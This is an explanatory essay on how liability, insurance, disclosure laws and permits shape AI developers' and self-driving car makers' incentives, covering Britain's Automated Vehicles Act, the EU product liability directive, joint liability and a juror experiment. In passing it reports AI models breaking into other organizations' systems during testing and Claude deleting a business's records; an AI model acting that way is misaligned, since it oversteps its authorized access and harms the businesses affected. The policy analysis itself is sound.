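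Insurance is unlikely to cover most of the harm from a large disaster. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that several large insurers, including AIG and W. R. Berkley, had asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI from some business policies. Verisk, which writes standard policy forms for the industry, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. The Financial Times had also reported that OpenAI had cover of up to $300 million for new kinds of AI risk, though one of its sources said the true figure was much lower. Even $300 million would pay for only a small part of the harm if a disaster injured thousands of people.

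These exclusions affect safety as well as compensation. An insurer that excludes AI has no reason to learn how a developer tests its models, unlike the insurer that inspects American nuclear plants. But a developer without insurance pays for ordinary accidents itself, which may make it more careful.

### The internalized share

This estimate of how much of the harm a developer bears starts with an ordinary break-in. Claims Journal's *Meta AI Model Hacks Another Company During Testing* (2026) links to a report that the average data breach now costs a record $5 million. That is probably too high for most of the 2026 cases, but it is convenient. The table's other numbers are assumptions, except the contract limit, which comes from Anthropic's standard business terms.

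| Harm | Assumptions | Internalized share |
|---|---|---|
| $5m break-in during a test, which the developer keeps quiet | 5% chance of a successful claim; developer pays all the damages | 5% |
| The same break-in, which the developer reports to the victim | 60% chance of a successful claim; contractor pays half | 30% |
| The same, but the public also hears and the developer loses an hour's revenue | As above, plus $7.7m in lost business | 184% |
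| $5m loss to a business customer paying $2,000 a month | Contract limits damages to a year's fees | 0.5% |
| $5 trillion catastrophe | Developer is worth $500bn and loses everything | 10% |

Anthropic earns more in an hour than the average breach costs, so lost business can easily exceed the damages. A developer might bear more than the full cost of a harm that becomes public, as Waymo might if it lost its California permits over a minor crash. But most small harms never become public. If one break-in in 50 became public and cost the developer 184% of the harm, while the other 49 cost it nothing, the developer would bear less than 4% of the harm on average.

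For ordinary harms, then, the share of the cost a developer bears probably depends more on whether anyone discovers the harm than on who was operating the model. A developer that operates its own model has the records that would reveal the harm, but it also chooses whether to examine them. A developer that reports everything could bear close to the full cost, while a less candid competitor with the same model and accidents could bear almost none.

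A developer's candor makes little difference in a catastrophe, because everyone would know about the harm. Damages and lost business would destroy the developer's value, but its owners cannot lose more than the company is worth. Suppose a $1 billion precaution would lower the chance of a $5 trillion disaster by a tenth of a percentage point. It would reduce the expected harm by $5 billion, so society should want it. But it would reduce the expected loss to the developer in the table by only $500 million, so the developer would not pay for it on financial grounds alone.

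Its managers might buy it anyway, because a disaster on that scale could reach them and their families. But each of them would bear only a tiny part of the harm, and a competitor may be about to release its own model. The developer also becomes more careful as it becomes more valuable, since it has more to lose, but it would have to be worth $2.5 trillion to bear half of a $5 trillion loss.

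## Can the law give sellers the incentives of operators?

A company that sells an autonomous system usually pays for less of the harm it causes than an operator would, because its customers share the blame. Lawmakers can raise the seller's share without making it run a fleet. They can require a named company to be legally responsible for each machine, whoever owns it, refuse permits to companies that won't accept liability, hold a maker responsible for as long as it can update its product, or impose duties directly on AI developers. But making companies liable because they control a system gives them a reason to give up that control.

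### A responsible company for every car

Under UK Parliament's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* (2024), every car that the government authorizes to drive itself must always have a company responsible for it, called an "authorised self-driving entity". This will be the company that developed the car, or possibly its software supplier, and not the individual user, according to SCL's *The UK's Automated Vehicles Act*. The company must have a good reputation and sound finances, and be able to keep the car driving safely and legally, whoever owns it.

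The Act also lets the government license a second company, the operator, for trips with nobody in charge of the car. The operator must detect and respond to problems during the trip. If Tesla sold Cybercabs to a British taxi company, Tesla would probably be responsible for how the cars drove, and the taxi company for noticing if one stalled on a railway crossing.

A person in the driver's seat gets some protection too. UK Parliament (2024) provided that, with some exceptions, he is not criminally liable for how the car drives while it is driving itself. If the car signals him to take over, it must keep driving safely while he prepares, and must remain safe if he never responds. This makes it harder to use him as a moral crumple zone.

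Compensation is mostly handled separately. CMS's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* explains that insurers will pay injured road users under a 2018 law. Suppose a privately owned self-driving car does £3 million of harm to a pedestrian. She doesn't have to prove a defect, and the car's insurer pays her the full amount because British motor policies have no limit on cover for injuries to other people. The insurer can then try to recover the money from the developer. It has a much better chance than she would, because it can afford engineers and may have dozens of claims involving the same software. If it fails, car owners bear the cost through their premiums.

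The threat of suspension is the part of the Act that could bring a seller's incentives closest to an operator's. The government can suspend or withdraw an authorization if a car commits a traffic violation or no longer drives safely enough, and can suspend it while investigating a suspected problem. One authorization can cover every car of a type, so a seller could lose permission for all its customers' cars at once. A seller that breaks the rules may also have to compensate road users, even for "inconvenience" or "annoyance". A company might therefore have to pay when its car blocks a fire engine, which cost robotaxi operators in San Francisco almost nothing.

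Most of the system is not yet operating, and the government is aiming for 2027, according to Carrilho, writing for Net Zero Compare in September 2026. Companies have been able to seek permits for driverless passenger services since May 2026, but Popa's *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat* (2026) found that this route was still unused in early September. The British developer Wayve had licensed its London cars, which carry Uber passengers, as private hire vehicles, so they needed a human driver. The London Assembly Transport Committee's *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026) lists criteria for consenting to these services that go beyond crashes, including congestion, accessibility and interaction with the emergency services.

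California's notices for traffic violations are narrower and do not compensate anyone, but they are already in force. The police can send one to a driverless car's manufacturer or its operator (Asche, 2026, *Autonomous Vehicles*). A company that sold driverless cars to private owners could therefore still receive notices about them. Manufacturers must also be able to direct cars away from an emergency within two minutes of a request, so a seller would presumably need some of a fleet operator's remote controls.

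Most states have done less. Axios reported in July 2026 that bills on autonomous vehicles had failed in at least seven states and that Congress had not passed a law. A bill in Washington, D.C., would tax robotaxi operators 15 cents a mile to discourage empty cars from circling. Such a tax can make a company pay for congestion, which lawsuits rarely accomplish.

### Permits for companies that accept liability

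Miller's proposal to give permits only to companies that accept full liability would address compensation more directly than Britain's Act does. As Changing Lanes describes it, the injured person would deal with one company, which could later recover money from its suppliers. A carmaker could not use its subscription terms to avoid this liability, as Mercedes tried to do. Miller thinks Texas could adopt the rule without new legislation, because its motor vehicle department can already add conditions to permits.

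The proposal leaves unclear whether the company has to pay when a pedestrian steps out from behind a van and even a careful driver could not have stopped. If it does, the rule is close to Wansley's contact responsibility. If not, the company's lawyers can still argue over each crash, although they can no longer blame the person in the driver's seat.

The main objection is that liability could keep a useful technology off the road. *The Coming Collision Between Autonomous Vehicles and the Liability System* (Marchant and Lindor, 2012) cites a federal study of 5,471 crashes in which the driver was the main cause of 5,096 and the vehicle of only 130. Suppose human-driven cars have 1,000 crashes and their makers are liable for 24 of them, about the same proportion as the vehicle caused in the study. If driverless cars had only 200 crashes but their makers were liable for all of them, the makers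 would face about eight times as many claims despite 800 fewer crashes.

Marchant and Lindor doubt that a good overall record would protect a manufacturer in court. A jury would ask whether a slightly different version of the car would have prevented the crash, not whether the car was safer than a human driver. An expert can nearly always describe such a version, and the change looks cheap compared with a death. In the 1990s, General Motors defended one of its pickup trucks by arguing that it was as safe overall as other vehicles. One jury still awarded $101 million in punitive damages over the position of the fuel tank, though an appeals court later overturned the verdict.

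Congress has sometimes limited liability to protect a useful product, as it did for childhood vaccines in 1986. Marchant and Lindor acknowledge that such protection reduces the pressure on manufacturers to keep making small safety improvements. They suggest the protection may still be worthwhile if it puts safer cars on the road sooner.

Miller also considers the worry that small companies might not be able to get insurance. Suppose two robotaxi companies each expect to cause $1 million of harm a year. An insurer might charge the one with 100 million miles of records $1.2 million and the newcomer $3 million, because it cannot tell how safe the newcomer's cars are. The same rule would then cost the newcomer more, even though its cars are equally safe.

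In the first of his two replies, Miller cites the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith's observation that in 1993, experts expected systems such as adaptive cruise control to be uninsurable unless the law limited liability. Companies introduced them over the next 25 years without such limits. But drivers remained responsible for cars with cruise control, so its makers never took on the liability that a robotaxi company accepts.

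His other reply, that small companies may prefer a predictable cost, is stronger. An insurer can price liability that a company accepts in advance much more easily than it can price the chance of a $243 million verdict like the one in *Benavides*. But a company that accepted liability to get a permit could still face punitive damages, and Miller concedes that a $200 million award could destroy a small firm. Lawmakers would have to limit such awards to make the cost predictable.

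### Europe's new product liability rules

The European Union has tied liability to continuing control. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) makes manufacturers liable for injuries that defective products cause, even if the manufacturers were not careless. It applies to products that companies put on the market or into service from December 9, 2026, the date by which member states must write it into national law. It treats software as a product, and under its preamble this includes AI systems, even when customers use them over the internet. OpenAI and Anthropic would therefore count as manufacturers of their hosted models.

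Product liability law has usually judged a product as it was when the manufacturer sold it. A European manufacturer can still escape liability by proving that the defect probably arose later. But it loses this defense if the defect comes from software, an update, or the lack of an update needed for safety, and the cause was within its control. A manufacturer keeps control of a product for as long as it can supply updates.

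The change would matter a great deal to Tesla. Under Florida law, the standard for the car in *Benavides* was what was technically possible when Tesla made it in 2019. Under the directive, a court could also consider what Tesla learned in later years, while it could still update the car. If the owner ignored an available update, Tesla would generally not be liable for the resulting harm. The directive doesn't require companies to provide updates, but it makes them liable if a product becomes unsafe without one.

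A careless driver would no longer reduce what a manufacturer owes to a bystander. The jury in *Benavides* assigned Tesla 33% of $129 million in damages. If a European court valued the harm at the same amount and found the car defective, Tesla would owe the victims all $129 million, though it could try to recover some from the driver. (European courts usually award much less than American ones for the same injury.) In the formula for what a developer expects to pay, the seller's share of the damages, s, rises from one third to as much as 1, close to an operator's.

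The directive should also raise d, the chance that a victim brings a successful claim. A company that refuses to disclose relevant evidence faces a presumption that its product was defective. If a case is too technical for the victim to prove in full, a court can accept that a defect was likely, and the victim does not have to explain how the AI works. Contracts cannot limit what a manufacturer owes an injured person under the directive, so the liability caps in AI developers' standard terms would not apply to these claims.

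But the directive lets people claim only for death, physical injury, medically recognized psychological harm, and damage to property or data that they do not use for work. Companies cannot claim at all. If a chatbot's defective design led to a user's suicide, his family might have a claim. The business that lost $5 million when Claude deleted its records would not have one, and neither would the organizations whose systems AI models entered during tests. Those victims would have to rely on contracts or other law.

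### Joint liability for AI developers and their customers

An AI developer's customer may be unable to pay its share of the damages. In the example of the supplier that lost $3 million when a start-up's AI product deleted its files, the model's developer was 60% to blame. If each company owes only its own share and the start-up is bankrupt, the supplier collects $1.8 million. Under joint and several liability, it could collect all $3 million from the developer.

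This gives the developer a reason to check that its customers are careful and have insurance. The rule can also go too far. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a victim who is 1% to blame for a $100,000 loss and could collect $99,000 from a rich defendant who is also only 1% to blame. Some states avoid this by applying the rule only to defendants with more than half of the blame.

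The European directive makes manufacturers jointly liable when their defective products contribute to the same harm. The United States has no such general rule for AI. Colorado's 2026 law divides liability between developers and deployers according to fault, but only for claims that an automated decision was discriminatory. Kretschmer and colleagues also want to divide liability, and they expect this to make developers track their training data and learn how to retrain a model that does not comply with the law.

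A different problem is that jurors may blame the AI system itself. Nguyen and colleagues tested this with 199 Americans, recruited online to act as jurors. Each read two of four invented cases, which included a fake kidnapping with a cloned voice and an AI system that deleted a business's data. They divided the fault among the victim, the company that deployed the AI, the person who used it and the AI system. The researchers then told them that an AI system is not a legal person and cannot be at fault, and asked them to divide the fault again.

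About 36% of participants blamed the AI system in at least one case. They did so in 97 of the 389 answers that passed an attention check. In 71 of those 97 answers (73%), the victim, the user or both ended up with noticeably more blame once participants could no longer blame the AI.

Some of this is arithmetic. Three participants began with the same division of blame, and each revised it differently:

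| | Victim | Company | User | AI system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First answer of all three | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% |
| One gave the company all of the AI's share | 10% | 55% | 35% | – |
| One raised every share in proportion | 12% | 47% | 41% | – |
| One moved blame to the victim and the user | 25% | 30% | 45% | – |

The second participant in the table kept the balance between the parties the same, but the third changed it. Shifts like the third's occurred in 26 of 95 answers, or 27%. If the harm was $1 million, the company would owe $550,000 and the victim would bear $100,000 under the first participant's revised answer. Under the third's, the company would owe $300,000 and the victim would bear $250,000.

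An operator could therefore lose some of its incentive even when it alone controls the AI, if jurors treat the AI as partly independent of the company. But the participants decided without hearing from lawyers or other jurors. The experiment also had no control group that divided the fault twice without new information, so some of the changes may only show that people answer inconsistently.

Nguyen and colleagues recommend joint and several liability for anyone who carelessly deploys or uses generative AI. Nevada and Oregon already make a similar exception for hazardous substances. One fear is that jurors would invent some fault for a rich company so that the victim gets paid. The researchers explained one of four rules with a sharp threshold to some participants and showed them how much each party would pay. Only 10 of their 258 answers crossed the threshold, compared with 3 of 131 in a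 group that learned about rules without one. Joint liability would help a victim when blame moves to a user who cannot pay, but not in the 23 answers where blame moved only to the victim.

### Insurance, reports and audits

Joint liability does little if the developer can't pay the damages either. Requiring insurance, as the law does for nuclear plants, could help when a start-up with $10 million could cause a $500 million accident. But requiring $500 million of cover would barely affect a developer worth $500 billion, and no insurer could cover a $5 trillion catastrophe.

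Compulsory insurance for frontier AI developers remains a proposal in the United States. Several large insurers want to exclude AI from their policies, and if no insurer sold the required cover, the requirement would amount to a ban. The government might have to provide some of the insurance itself, at least until private insurers could estimate the risk.

Some states have instead required developers to reveal more. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), California has required large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days since January 2026. Its law also protects whistleblowers. From January 2027, New York will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to report incidents within 72 hours. A similar Illinois law takes effect at the same time. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier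 AI* (2026), Illinois is the first state to require annual independent audits, starting in 2028.

These laws do not make developers compensate anyone, and the fines are small. New York can fine a company up to $1 million for a first violation, which is about what Anthropic takes in every eight minutes. The laws could matter more by revealing incidents. If a developer has to report cases like Claude's break-ins, or an auditor may find them, it cannot count on victims staying unaware. But a report to a state agency helps victims only if the agency or the developer tells them.

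### Giving up control to avoid liability

The law could give AI developers a reason to give up control of their models, just as it gave the oil companies that Brooks studied a reason to supervise their contractors less closely. Suppose a hosted model does $20 million of harm a year and its developer bears 80% of it, or $16 million. If the developer published the weights, it could no longer stop misuse, and the harm would rise to $50 million a year. But few victims could trace the harm to the developer, so it would bear only 10%, or $5 million. Publishing the weights would save the developer $11 million a year and cost society $30 million.

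More generally, let C be the yearly harm while the developer keeps control and R the harm after it gives up control. The developer bears a share a of the first and b of the second, and control earns it V a year, mostly from selling access to the model. It gains financially by giving up control when:

aC − bR > V

In the example, aC − bR is $11 million, so the developer would publish the weights if selling access earned it less than that. If it bore the same share of the harm either way, it would never publish to avoid liability, because the harm is greater without control. With an 80% share, it would pay $40 million if it published and $16 million if it sold access. With a 10% share, it would pay $5 million and $2 million. High liability therefore creates this danger only when the developer's share is smaller after publishing.

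V is worth billions of dollars for a leading developer's best model, so the developer is unlikely to publish that model for this reason. The temptation is greater with an old model that few customers still pay for. Developers can also give up control in smaller ways that cost them almost nothing, such as monitoring less or keeping fewer records.

Suppose monitoring costs $1 million a year and would reduce the harm from a model from $20 million to $16 million, but would also create records that raise victims' chance of winning from 10% to 50%. The developer would expect to pay $2 million without monitoring and $9 million with it ($8 million in damages and $1 million for the monitoring), so it would choose not to monitor. If courts presumed that a developer without records was responsible, and victims won half of their claims either way, the developer would expect to pay $10 million without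 monitoring and still $9 million with it, so it would choose to monitor.

The European directive gives sellers some of the incentives of operators. Courts can presume a defect if a company withholds evidence or if its product lacks record-keeping that the law requires. But a company that never collected the information, and had no duty to, avoids both presumptions.

The rules also differ in what a company gains by giving up control:

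| Rule | Who answers | For what | In force? | Effect of giving up control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain's responsible company | The developer; the car's insurer pays victims first | Keeping the car safe and legal | Full operation planned for 2027 | The government can withdraw the car's authorization |
| California's notices | Manufacturer or operator | Driverless cars' traffic violations | Since July 2026 | Police can still send notices to the manufacturer |
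| Conditional permits | Permit holder | Incidents while its system drives | Proposal | None, if the permit covers cars it has sold |
| European directive | Manufacturer | Injuries and damage to private property or data | For products from December 9, 2026 | Ends liability for some later defects |
| Joint liability for AI | Careless developers, deployers and users | All the damages the victim can claim | Proposal in the US | Depends on whether a court considers the release careless |
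| Compulsory AI insurance | Developer and its insurer | Harm up to the insured amount | Proposal | None, if the developer must buy long-term cover before release |
| State AI laws | Large developers | Safety frameworks and incident reports; audits in Illinois | California now; New York and Illinois from January 2027 | The developer learns of fewer incidents to report |

Britain's rule is the hardest to escape. A car must have a responsible company for as long as it is authorized to drive itself, so a developer cannot sell the car and disappear. This works because the government can register cars and the police can stop them, but nobody can do the same with every copy of a downloaded AI model.

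The European rule is weaker against a developer that gives up control. Suppose two companies release similar models in 2027, one hosted and one with open weights. In 2028, researchers discover that a common question makes both models give dangerous medical advice, a defect nobody could have found in 2027. The advice then injures a user of each model. The host can still correct its model, so it is liable if it failed to. The open-weight developer can argue that it lost control before anyone could have discovered the defect. A court might reply that the developer could have published a corrected version. But then publishing one might protect the developer even if few people installed it.

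The directive also exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. This protects volunteers and researchers, who would otherwise risk ruin by sharing their work. It is less clear how the exemption applies to a company such as Moonshot, which gives away a model's weights but also sells access to the model. Supplying a product free of charge can still be commercial under the directive. If the exemption did apply, a business that built the model into its own product would be liable for the model's defects, even though it might know far less about them than Moonshot.

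Lawmakers could reduce the incentive to give up control by making a developer liable, for a fixed number of years, for foreseeable harm from its decision to release the weights. They could also require the developer to buy insurance covering those years before it releases the model, so that it faces a premium for the harm that might follow while it can still decide to keep the model on its own servers. The premium would be only a rough estimate, and it could stop a university from publishing a model that does more good than harm. Lawmakers could limit that risk by applying the requirement only to the most capable models.
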